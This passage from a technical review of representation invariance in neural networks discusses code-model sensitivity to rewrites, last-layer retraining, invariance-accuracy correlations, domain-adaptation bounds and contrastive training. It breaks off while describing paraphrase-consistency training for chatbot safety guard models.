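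Larger models were usually somewhat less sensitive to spacing, in contrast to the vision-language models. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate was 7.07% with 1.5 billion parameters, 8.87% with 7 billion and 5.71% with 32 billion. But for changes in naming style, the rate rose slightly with size, from 7.73% to 8.27%.

In the largest Qwen model, Li and colleagues also compared representations before and after each rewrite, using the vector of the last piece in each altered sequence. Its cosine similarity to the original was close to 0 at the input, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the last layer. A value near 0 is expected at the input because "ial" and " factorial" are different entries in the model's vocabulary. The rise shows that the representations of the two versions become more similar as the model processes them, much as those of paraphrases do in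 the middle layers.

Two spacing changes did not follow this pattern. Similarity stayed low even in the middle layers when a rewrite changed "()" to "( )" or put a space between a closing bracket and a full stop. Li and colleagues say that the models are also most sensitive to these two rewrites, but only "( )" is on their own list of the most disruptive specific spacing changes. The other two changes on that list, a space after a full stop and a space before a semicolon, are not among those with low similarity in the middle layers, so a rewrite can change many results even if it leaves those layers fairly similar.

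The comparison is good evidence that similarity varies with depth, but it does not show which shifts in the vectors caused the results to change. It does not separate the inputs whose results changed from the rest, and it has no baseline distance. It also covers only one position, while the model uses the vectors at every position to produce its answer.

### A new head on an old encoder

In the counting study, the information seemed to be present but had too little influence on the answer. If the same is true of an ordinary classifier, replacing its head should fix it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using data in which a nuisance feature usually occurs with one of the classes. In Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training pictures, and classifiers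 trained on them do badly on the rare pictures where the two don't match.

They trained a network in the ordinary way, then froze the encoder and replaced the head with a new linear one, trained on a small set of held-out data that contained every combination equally often. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" usually signal that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of religion, gender or race are the nuisance.

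| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups as in the training data, where the nuisance is a useful clue.

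The encoder was exactly the same before and after, so the invariance of its representations to backgrounds could not have changed. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group still rose by 18 points. A model can therefore generalise much better without its representations becoming more invariant.

An artificial task shows the separation more clearly. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and in training the two always matched. The classifier relied on the digit alone, so its accuracy was 0% on test images where the halves disagreed. When the harder object was another handwritten digit or an item of clothing, a new linear head could still identify it with high accuracy. When it was a car or a truck, the new head did much worse, so the encoder had apparently either not learned enough about the object or not stored it in a form that a linear head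 could use.

Later work confirmed the improvement but qualified the explanation. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin in which many of the harmless cases, but none of the cancers, had a coloured patch next to them. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on cancers but fell from 94% to 78% on harmless cases without a patch. The retrained layer gave zero weight to 96% of the encoder's outputs. Some of the outputs it kept responded to the skin lesion in photographs without a patch, but to the patch in photographs that had one.

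A linear head can sometimes remove a nuisance by subtracting one output from another. If one output measures the lesion plus the patch and another measures only the patch, their difference measures the lesion. But if the patch suppresses the response to the lesion, subtraction cannot recover that response. Le and colleagues based this part of their analysis on heat maps of selected images, and they accept that such maps may be inaccurate. The analysis shows a plausible limit of the method, but not how common the problem is.

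*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported large gains without group labels, even when the held-out data used to train the new head were not balanced across groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason by varying the group balance in both stages of training. A new head brought a significant gain only when its data were better balanced than the original network's. Methods that had seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

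Replacing the head is therefore not enough on its own. But Hill and colleagues also found that training only a new head did about as well on the worst group as training the whole network on data with the same balance, particularly on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This supports the original claim about the encoder, because if the encoder had lacked the necessary information, retraining the whole network on better data should have helped considerably more than retraining only the head.

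### Swapping heads and activations

These studies suggest two tests for finding where a model goes wrong. One replaces the head while keeping the encoder, and the other replaces some of the activations (the numbers the network's inner layers compute for a particular input) while keeping the head.

The first test is to freeze the encoder, train a new head of the same type on balanced data, and compare it with the old head on examples that neither has seen. If the new head is right where the old one was wrong, the representation contains what the task needs and the old head does not use it properly. If the new head also fails, the information may be missing or, as with a retrained probe, just hard to read. Hill and colleagues' result shows that this test needs a control, which is a second new head trained on data with the original imbalance. Comparing the two new heads shows how much of the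 gain comes from training a head from scratch and how much from balancing the data.

In the second test, the model runs on an input x and on its transformed version T(x), for which it gives a different answer. It then runs on T(x) again, with the activation at one place inside the model replaced by the activation from the run on x. If the model now gives its answer to x, the difference at that place helped cause the change in answer. If it still gives its answer to T(x), the later layers may ignore that difference or get the same information from another position.

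The test is informative only when it replaces part of the representation, such as one position, one block's output or one direction. Since f(x) = c(h(x)), inserting the complete representation of x always gives the answer for x. In the parcel classifier, whose head has weights of 2 and −1, the paraphrase moved the representation from (1.2, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.9) and the score from 2.1 to 0.7. Restoring only the first entry gives (1.2, 0.9) and a score of 1.5. Restoring only the second gives (0.8, 0.3) and a score of 1.3. The first entry therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 1.4 drop in score, and the second for 0.6. In a network with many layers, the shares may not add up to the total change, because one part can alter the effect of another.

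| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, new head | The new head is right | The information is there, and the old head underuses it |
| Same encoder, new head | The new head is wrong too | The information is missing or hard to read |
| Same head, some activations replaced | The original answer returns | The difference at that place affects the answer |
| Same head, some activations replaced | The answer does not change | Later layers ignore the difference or get the information elsewhere |

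Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, combined the two approaches on three models and twelve sets of questions. They could read the visual evidence for the right answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. Consistent with this, swapping activations between runs changed the answer only in the late layers. A probe alone would have shown that the models had the evidence, but not how little they used it.

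The same tests could settle some of the open questions above. In Llama-3.2-3B, one could insert the layer-26 block's output from the run with commas into the run with spaces. If the model then answered 10, this would show that the block's output is enough to correct the error, which was not shown by removing the block. For the pictures with messages on them, one could train a new head to predict which option the message named, using the vector before the answer. If it succeeded on pictures whose answer had not changed, at least part of the movement would be a record of the text, and a model that can read ought to have such a record.

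## Whether invariance goes with better generalisation

Part of the link between invariance and accuracy is simple arithmetic. Suppose T preserves the correct answer. If a model gives different answers to x and T(x), at least one of them is wrong. So if it changes its answer on a fraction r of the pairs, its accuracy, averaged over original and transformed inputs, cannot exceed

1 − r/2.

A model that changes 30% of its answers is therefore at most 85% accurate. If a model is highly accurate on both versions, its answers must be mostly invariant. Invariant answers do not imply high accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. The inequality also does not involve the representation. Only experiments can show whether more invariant models are usually more accurate, and whether the invariance is the reason.

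### Accuracy and invariance across 150 image models

*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) compares 150 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It uses eight test sets, one of which came from the same source as the training data. The others included newly collected photographs, sketches, artworks, blurred photographs, and photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

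Deng and colleagues rotated each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and in a second test removed its colour. They scored each pair by its "effective invariance" (EI). If the model predicts the same class for both pictures, with probabilities p and p′,

EI = √(p × p′),

and otherwise EI is 0. A model that is 90% sure of a dog in the original and 40% sure in the rotated version scores √0.36 = 0.6.

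More accurate models had higher average EI. For rotation, the correlation between accuracy and average EI was between 0.915 and 0.938 on six of the test sets, and for removing colour it was between 0.841 and 0.940. On the two hardest sets, where 83 of the models were less than 20% accurate, the correlation was still at least 0.88, although the rankings by accuracy and by EI agreed less well. A further 90 models trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

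EI uses only the model's output, so these results do not show whether the encoders gave both pictures the same vector. EI also rises with confidence, so it is not a pure measure of prediction invariance. A model that outputs identical probabilities for both pictures, with 40% for its top class, is perfectly invariant but scores only 0.40, while a model whose confidence in the same class falls from 95% to 80% scores 0.87. Accurate classifiers are often confident, so confidence may explain part of the correlation.

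Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. If more accurate models change their output less, JS divergence should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy.

| Test set | Correlation of accuracy with EI | Correlation of accuracy with JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.929 | −0.861 |
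| Artworks and other renditions | 0.928 | −0.173 |
| Sketches | 0.915 | 0.131 |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty | 0.910 | −0.297 |

On the three unusual sets the relation nearly disappears, which Deng and colleagues regard as a defect of the JS divergence. On hard pictures a model often spreads its probability over many classes, and two such distributions can be close even when their top classes differ. The criticism is fair, but a model that is unsure about everything, and so hardly reacts to rotation, really is stable without being accurate. The strong correlation on unusual pictures depends on counting confidence as part of invariance.

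The comparison also doesn't show why accuracy and invariance rise together. Fifty of the 150 models were trained on additional pictures, and these models tended to have higher accuracy and higher EI. Additional pictures show objects in more orientations, but they also add every other kind of variety, so they could have raised accuracy and invariance separately. Deng and colleagues note that networks designed to be invariant to rotation might not follow the trend. Such networks would be a more informative test, because their designers change the invariance directly.

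Later results give less support to a general link. Among the vision-language models that Wani and colleagues tested in 2026, the larger ones were mostly more accurate, but in many cases they also changed their answers more.

Even if invariance doesn't cause better generalisation, the correlation could help estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures, because calculating EI doesn't require the correct answers. Deng and colleagues tested three models on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, and each model's accuracy rose and fell with its EI (correlations above 0.93).

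### Why training on altered copies can help

Engineers often train image classifiers on altered copies of images, a practice called data augmentation. Zhu, An and Huang (2021) offer a theory of why this helps in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*. The work is also a chapter of Zhu's dissertation, *The Many Faces of Generalization* (2025).

Suppose eight training pictures show four objects, each once in its original form and once mirrored. A model that is invariant to mirroring must give both pictures of an object the same answer. It can therefore give only four independent answers instead of eight, so it is less able to memorise chance patterns in the training set. The four original pictures are a "sample cover", a subset from which the transformations can recover the whole set.

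Real training sets seldom contain exact mirror images, so the definition allows approximate matches. Zhu measures the distance between two pictures as the length of the shortest path from one to the other. Moving between transformed versions of the same training picture adds nothing to that length, and every other move adds its ordinary length. A subset is a cover at resolution ε if every training picture lies within ε of some member. The sample covering number, N(ε), is the size of the smallest such subset.

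The theory connects this number to generalisation through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a class can match labels assigned at random to the training inputs. If some model in the class can match almost any labels, a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. For exactly invariant models with outputs between −B and B, Zhu proves that

complexity ≤ 24B √(N(0)/n),

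where n is the number of training examples. If 1,000 pictures consist of 100 objects in ten transformed versions each, N(0) is 100, and the bound is about a third of what it would be without invariance.

The bound is very loose. The complexity can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the cover is smaller than 1/576 of the training set. In practice N(0) often equals n. Zhu points out, for example, that no two pictures in CIFAR-10 are rotated versions of each other. A second theorem allows for approximate matches. It assumes that a model's output changes by at most κ times the change in its input, so replacing every picture with its nearest member of the cover adds an error of at most κε. However, making a model invariant may also raise κ, which could cancel the benefit.

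The covering number still proved useful for choosing between augmentations. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, cropping gave the smallest number, and it also helped most in training:

| Augmentation | Test accuracy, 100 pictures per class | Test accuracy, full training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 85.4% |
| Mirroring | 44.2% | 89.7% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 89.9% |
| Cropping | 50.5% | 92.5% |

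On ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, changing the viewpoint gave both the smallest number and the largest gain, from 67.8% to 78.1% with 100 pictures per class. The new viewpoints came from 24 rendered pictures of each object and showed sides that cropping or rotating the original picture could not reveal. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from invariance.

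The theory limits the gap between training and test accuracy, but a model with a small gap can still have poor accuracy on both. Zhu, An and Huang illustrate this in their last experiment, where they trained the ShapeNet classifier with a penalty for changing its output when the viewpoint changed, and gave the penalty more and more weight.

| Weight of the penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap, in points | Answers unchanged under the worst change of viewpoint |
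|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 91.81% | 8.19 | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 93.87% | 6.11 | 83.1% |
| 1 | 99.58% | 94.68% | 4.90 | 86.9% |
| 10 | 95.67% | 93.56% | 2.11 | 89.2% |
| 100 | 92.89% | 91.85% | 1.03 | 89.8% |

Invariance and test accuracy rose together up to a weight of 1. Beyond that, invariance kept rising while test accuracy fell. At a weight of 100, test accuracy was the same as at 0, although the classifier kept 90% of its answers instead of 62%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank throughout, but at the higher weights this was because training accuracy fell.

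This is better evidence about causes than the comparison of 150 models, because the researchers changed the penalty and kept the network type and task the same. It suggests that moderate prediction invariance improves accuracy on this task and that more can reduce it. The researchers applied the penalty to the output, so the encoder may not have become invariant.

### Shared features or separate ones

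A classifier can learn to recognise altered pictures without an invariant representation. Suppose one unit (a single entry of the representation) responds to sharp pictures of dogs and another to blurred ones. A sharp picture then gives the vector (1, 0) and a blurred one gives (0, 1). A head with weights (1, 1) scores both as 1, although the two vectors are at right angles.

A network may be trained on both sharp and blurred dogs but only on sharp cats. If it uses shared units, so that blurring leaves the vector of any picture unchanged, a head that has learned cats from sharp pictures also recognises blurred cats. If it has separate units for blurred dogs, its training on them has taught it nothing about blurred cats.

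Zaidi, Boix and colleagues based an experiment on this difference. Their 2020 paper, *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, is an early version of the 2023 study by Jang and colleagues. Zaidi and colleagues trained networks on every category but showed only some categories in transformed form. They then measured accuracy on transformed pictures from both groups of categories, with the network always choosing among all the categories. One type of network learned to recognise 388 people from their faces, and another learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

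The networks could be accurate on transformed pictures without being invariant to the transformation. When only a few people appeared in transformed pictures during training, accuracy on new transformed pictures of those people was close to 100%, but the networks did badly on transformed pictures of everyone else. They seem to have used the transformation itself as a clue, since any blurred picture in the training set, for example, had to show one of those few people. This would explain why they mostly mistook other people in transformed pictures for members of that group.

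As the number of transformed categories grew, accuracy on the remaining ones rose, but by very different amounts:

| Transformation | Effect on categories never seen transformed |
|---|---|
| Colour changes | High accuracy after only a few transformed categories |
| Blur and similar filters | A large, gradual rise |
| Making the picture thinner | A smaller rise |
| Rotation by 90 or 180 degrees | A rise of only a few percentage points |

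The results for colour are partly due to networks trained only on ordinary pictures already performing fairly well under colour changes. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is difficult because it rearranges the picture spatially. Blurring alters each small region where it is, whereas rotation moves the eyes, nose and mouth to new places, and a network of this type relates distant parts of a picture poorly.

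To find out whether the representation had become invariant, they compared each unit's activity on a picture, a, with its activity on the transformed picture, a′:

invariance = 1 − |a′ − a| / (a′ + a).

Activities of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.86, and a unit that responds to only one of the two pictures scores 0. A unit that never responds is as uninformative as the constant encoder, so they counted only pictures that activated the unit. Accuracy depended almost entirely on these active units, since switching off the other 80% to 90% for each picture lowered it by less than one percentage point overall.

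In the layer before the output, average invariance rose with the number of categories transformed in training. This invariance correlated with accuracy on categories the network had never seen transformed, but it was not necessary for high accuracy on those it had. An invariant representation is therefore most useful for combinations missing from the training data, such as a familiar face with an unfamiliar blur.

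Zaidi and colleagues conclude that invariance drives accuracy on these unseen combinations. The experiment supports this but does not prove it, because they changed the training data, which could have affected invariance and accuracy separately. A stricter test would make particular units more or less invariant while keeping the data the same.

Rotation invariance can carry over to new categories if designers build it into the network. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short vector and rebuilds the picture from it. The encoder, the part that compresses, outputs the angle of rotation separately, so the vector does not have to record it. After training on rotated digits from 0 to 4, the encoder also gave rotated copies of the digits 5 to 9 similar vectors. It also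 did well on pictures of clothing, although it had learned only from digits.

Gupta and colleagues found that the invariance itself generalised. They tested whether the vectors could be used to match a picture with a rotated copy of itself and distinguish it from a picture of another class. They did not test whether the vectors could be used to match two different photographs of the same person, as a face-recognition system must.

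### When matching two sources forces errors

Suppose the online shop wants to use its complaint classifier at a second shop that has no labelled messages. One common approach is to train the encoder until the vectors from the two shops have the same distribution, while training the head on the first shop's labels. The hope is that the head will work equally well for both shops if the vectors don't reveal which shop a message came from.

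Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that making the two distributions of vectors identical can guarantee errors. Suppose 50% of the first shop's messages are complaints and 90% of the second's. If the distributions are identical, any head will label the same share of each shop's messages as complaints. If that share is 50%, at least 40% of the second shop's messages will be labelled wrongly, and if it is 90%, at least 40% of the first shop's will be. For any share in between, the two error rates still add up to at least 40 percentage points.

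Zhao and colleagues' bound also covers distributions that match only partly. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates in the two shops, Y₁ and Y₂ the distributions of correct labels, and Z₁ and Z₂ the distributions of vectors. Let d be the square root of the JS divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the labels are at least as far apart as the vectors, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ (d(Y₁, Y₂) − d(Z₁, Z₂))².

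The proof follows a path from the first shop's correct labels to the second's. Within each shop, the distance between the distributions of correct and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Between the shops, the predicted labels can be no further apart than the vectors, because the head computes its predictions from the vectors alone. Adding the three steps gives

d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ √e₁ + d(Z₁, Z₂) + √e₂.

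The bound follows because (√e₁ + √e₂)² is never more than 2(e₁ + e₂).

For the two shops, the mixture halfway between the label distributions contains 70% complaints. The KL divergences of the two distributions from this mixture are 0.126 and 0.168 bits. Their average, 0.147, is the JS divergence, so d(Y₁, Y₂) is 0.383. With perfectly matched vectors, the errors must add up to at least ½ × 0.147 = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. This bound is correct but far below the 40 points from the direct argument. If the vectors still contain some information about the shop, so that d(Z₁, Z₂) is 0.2, the bound falls to 1.7 points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

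Equal label frequencies do not guarantee success either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs are single numbers. The first source's numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive examples. The second source's numbers are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Answering "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies every input correctly. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the first source's numbers and subtracts 1 from the second's. Both sources are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But the positive examples are in the upper half for the first source and in the lower half for the second. Any answer a head gives for a number is therefore right for one source and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

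Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict when they adapted classifiers from one collection of handwritten or photographed digits to another. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly at first, then slowly declined, even though training accuracy on the old collection kept improving. The collections contained each digit in different proportions, so the decline is consistent with the bound, but other effects of long training could also have caused it.

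The bound applies to the distribution of vectors as a whole, so it is not evidence against representation invariance, which concerns each input separately. An encoder can give every message the same vector as its paraphrases and still produce different distributions for the two shops, because the second shop's messages are not paraphrases of the first's. If they were, one for each original, both shops would have the same share of complaints and the bound would be zero.

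The distributions of vectors for originals and paraphrases can also match without the encoder being invariant on individual inputs. Suppose an encoder gives original complaints the vector (1, 0) and other original messages (0, 1), but swaps these vectors for paraphrases. If half the messages are complaints, the two distributions are identical, but every paraphrase has a different vector from its original, and a head trained on the originals misclassifies every paraphrase.

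### When the setting changes the correct answer

A third use of "invariant" concerns the relation between the vector and the label. Suppose a model learns to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in several hospitals. Many methods are designed to learn a representation whose relation to the diagnosis is the same in every hospital, so that once the vector is known, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis. This is a reasonable goal if the hospitals differ only in their scanners. If they also differ in how strictly they define pneumonia, the same X-ray can have different correct labels, and in general no representation achieves this.

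Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, aim instead for what they call a robust representation, one that predicts well on average in new hospitals. Their model computes a score from the X-ray and adds a number for each hospital, which represents how readily that hospital diagnoses pneumonia. It treats these numbers as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. For a new hospital, whose number is unknown, it averages its prediction over the possible values.

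They prove that the average error has three parts: the information about the label that the encoder discards, the error from the head's failure to use what the encoder keeps, and the error from not knowing the new hospital's standards. No method that sees only the X-ray can remove the third part. So with unlimited training data, discarding a nuisance never helps, and it hurts if the nuisance is informative.

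One of their simulations shows how a nuisance can be informative. The label is y = c + αe + noise, where c is a measured cause, e the effect of the setting, and α its strength. The model also receives s, a noisy trace of the setting that has no influence on y. An invariance method is meant to drop s, but s helps to estimate e, which does influence y. If α and all the variances are 1, their formula gives a lowest possible average error of ½ ln(4/3) = 0.144, measured as a KL divergence. The same calculation without s gives ½ ln(3/2) = 0.203. In the simulations, their method came close to the optimum when its assumptions held, and still had the lowest error of the methods compared when they did not.

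The results on real molecules are harder to interpret. The models had to predict activity in four laboratory tests for molecules with unfamiliar core structures. The new method had the highest accuracy in all four. In one test, it reached 82.8%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training and 72.1% for a well-known invariance method. But in that test and one other, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, which would happen if the model predicted the more common result for every molecule.

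The predicted probabilities are consistent with that suspicion. The new method had a Brier score of 0.149. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If 82.8% of the molecules in that test had the more common answer, a model that ignored the molecule and always gave that answer a probability of 82.8% would score 0.142, which is slightly better. The other methods may have done worse than the new one because they were overconfident, not because their representations were less useful.

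### Stability as the definition

If generalisation means stability, invariance of the output improves it by definition. Omar and colleagues take this approach. They measured how much the behaviour of eleven language models varied with changes to the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length or sentence form of a prompt. They used 16 prompts from each of six datasets and compared the models' responses, confidence, tendency to imitate the prompt's style and, where available, internal vectors.

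Each score runs from 0, for no change, to about 1. In every model, the wording of the responses changed by well over the 0.05 that Omar and colleagues set as their tolerance. For GPT-5.4, the score was 0.414 when they compared the words of the responses, but only 0.056 when they compared the meanings. Much of the instability was therefore probably harmless rephrasing, which they acknowledge is possible. On most measures, the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were at least as unstable as smaller ones from the same families. None of the scores measures accuracy, so the study cannot show whether stable models are right more often.

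It does include a measure of the representation. For each altered prompt, Omar and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the last word piece's vectors before and after the change, averaged over all layers. They then subtracted 1 and divided by 2, so their tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.90. They give no baseline distance. For encoder A in the earlier example, even unrelated texts had a similarity of 0.93, so replacing a prompt with an entirely different one would have counted as stable.

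If these vectors and the response both change, that does not show that one change caused the other. Omar and colleagues say that their framework does not identify the internal components responsible, and they suggest swapping activations between runs as future work. They could not observe the internal vectors of the three closed models in the study.

The cause is even harder to find when the system being tested is an agent, which works through many steps and uses other software. Suppose an agent has to fix a tax calculation in a large program after someone has renamed the function price_with_tax to x7, as in the earlier example. The agent searches the files for "tax", doesn't find the function, and edits something else. The encoder never received the function's code, so the failure is no evidence about how the encoder represents it.

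Small differences also accumulate. If a rewrite has a 2% chance of changing the agent's course at each of 20 steps, about 33% of runs (1 − 0.98²⁰) will change course at least once. Someone comparing only final results could not distinguish this from a single step that fails a third of the time. To trace a failure to the representation, they would have to isolate one step, keep the files and history the same except for the name, and apply the activation-swapping test described earlier.

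## Training for invariance in the representation or in the output

Engineers can also train a model to be invariant by applying the training objective to either the encoder's vectors or the model's answers. As shown earlier, the model must give the same answer to inputs with equal vectors, but it can also do so for inputs with different vectors.

### Two losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. The simplest loss for invariance is the distance between h(x) and h(T(x)), but the constant encoder reduces it to zero. A contrastive loss therefore also pushes different inputs apart. For a batch of B inputs, a common form is

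L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(xᵢ, T(xᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, T(xⱼ))/τ) ].

Here s(a, b) is the cosine similarity of h(a) and h(b), and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose a batch contains two messages and τ is 0.1. A complaint has a similarity of 0.9 to its own paraphrase and 0.2 to the paraphrase of the other message. The fraction is then e⁹/(e⁹ + e²) = 0.999, so the complaint adds almost nothing to the loss. The constant encoder makes every similarity 1, so the fraction is 1/2 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. In a batch of 512, its loss would be log 512, or 6.2.

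The loss depends only on differences between similarities. Similarities of 0.5 and −0.2 would give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, although the paraphrase would be much further from its original. A low contrastive loss therefore shows that the encoder can match each paraphrase to its message, which is a weaker property than representation invariance.

A consistency loss compares the outputs instead, for example with

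L = |f(x) − f(T(x))|.

In the parcel classifier, the two messages have scores of 2.1 and 0.7, so the loss is 1.4. Changing the head's weights from (2, −1) to (3, 2) gives both messages a score of 4.2 and reduces the loss to zero without changing their vectors. Training could also keep the old head and move the paraphrase's vector from (0.8, 0.9) to (1.6, 1.1). The paraphrase's score would match the original's at 2.1, but its vector would be 0.89 away from the original's instead of 0.72.

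This loss also has a trivial solution, a model that gives every input the same answer. Training therefore has to tie the answers to the input, for example by using correct labels or the answers the model gave before this training.

### Equivalent programs

He et al. used a contrastive loss to make code encoders less sensitive to the six rewrites described earlier, such as renaming variables. They started from four encoders with about 125 million parameters each: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two versions of ContraBERT. The ContraBERT versions had already gone through a different kind of contrastive training.

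The usual loss needed a correction. The same function can appear several times in a batch with different rewrites, and the formula above would push these equivalent versions apart. He and colleagues gave all versions of a function the same identifier and used

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ],

where zᵢ is the vector of program i, scaled to length 1. The first sum runs over P(i), the other versions of the same function in the batch, and the second over every program except i. The encoders also continued their original training task, predicting hidden pieces of code.

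He and colleagues then fine-tuned each encoder for two tasks. In clone detection, the encoder has to rank programs that solve the same problem above all others by cosine similarity, and a perfect ranking scores 100. In classification, the model has to identify which problem a program solves. The test programs came in their original form and with all the applicable rewrites combined. These are average scores over four collections of programs, before and after the invariance training:

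| Encoder | Clone detection, original | Clone detection, rewritten | Classification, original | Classification, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 75.7 → 78.7 | 48.7 → 55.8 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 55.0 → 62.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 77.8 → 80.3 | 52.1 → 59.3 | 96.4 → 96.4 | 59.9 → 63.2 |
| ContraBERT_C | 78.8 → 79.0 | 50.7 → 57.7 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 58.1 → 62.6 |
| ContraBERT_G | 79.8 → 80.3 | 53.3 → 59.6 | 96.4 → 96.4 | 59.7 → 62.9 |

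Before this training, rewriting the programs lowered the encoders' scores by 26 to 28 points in clone detection and 36 to 41 in classification. The training recovered a median of only 29.6% of the loss in clone detection and 8.7% in classification. Scores on the original programs fell in only one of the 16 comparisons for each task, by 0.30 and 0.14 points. He and colleagues advise caution about differences that small because they ran each configuration once.

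They call contrastive learning the main source of the gains, but their control suggests a more even split. Training CodeBERT on rewritten programs without the contrastive loss raised its average score for rewritten clone detection from 48.7 to 52.6, more than half of the way to the full method's 55.8. The contrastive loss seems to matter more for the original programs. Without it, CodeBERT's score on one collection fell from 85.5 to 83.9, while the full method raised it to 88.8.

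The training acted on the vectors, but the tests measured performance on tasks. He and colleagues show the vectors only in a two-dimensional plot for five problems, and give no distances between programs and their rewrites. They rewrote the whole test set for clone detection, so a high score there shows that rewritten solutions to a problem are close to one another, but not that each is close to its own original. They also did not try the simpler option of adding rewritten programs only during fine-tuning.

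### A small network on a frozen encoder

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, left the encoder alone. They averaged the word vectors from a frozen BERT model and trained a small network to compress the 768 entries of the average into 128. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the original 768 entries from these. The total loss adds a reconstruction term to the contrastive one:

(1/768) × (‖ẑ(T(x)) − z(x)‖² + ‖ẑ(x) − z(x)‖²),

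where z(x) is BERT's vector for the sentence and ẑ is the decoder's reconstruction. The decoder has to recover the original sentence's vector even when it starts from the altered sentence. This penalises the compressed vector for losing too much information.

The transformations replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, masked them, or deleted them. Heydari and colleagues altered 70% of these words during training and between 10% and 90% in the tests. They used each altered sentence to search for its original among 3,000 sentences. With 90% of the words masked, searching with the new vectors found the right sentence 66% of the time. The next best was SimCSE, an earlier contrastive encoder, at 16%. With 90% deleted, the figures were 47% and 13%. The new vectors for altered sentences were also closer to those for the originals than BERT's were, with an average cosine similarity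 of 0.78 against 0.52 for masking and 0.73 against 0.53 for deletion.

At the lowest strengths, however, all the encoders had similar cosine values, and SimCSE was slightly ahead for masking. The largest gains therefore come from the changes least likely to preserve meaning. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong alterations can change the meaning, and they describe their result as stability, not semantic equivalence. Standard grammatical taggers also label "not" as an adverb, so unless the researchers excluded it, some training pairs would have pushed the encoder to represent a sentence and its opposite similarly.

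In this study, both the training and the measurement concerned the representation. The results hardly varied over six complete training runs. The tests used the same three kinds of alteration as the training, and did not cover ordinary paraphrases, small changes of meaning, or whether the new vectors are useful for any other task. BERT's own vectors are just as sensitive as before, because the training changed only the added network.

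### Guard models and their verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained for invariance in the output of guard models, which estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe. One of these models scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

For each response, they had a language model write a set of paraphrases and filter out those that changed the meaning. They then chose a target score p̂ for the whole set and minimised

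(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

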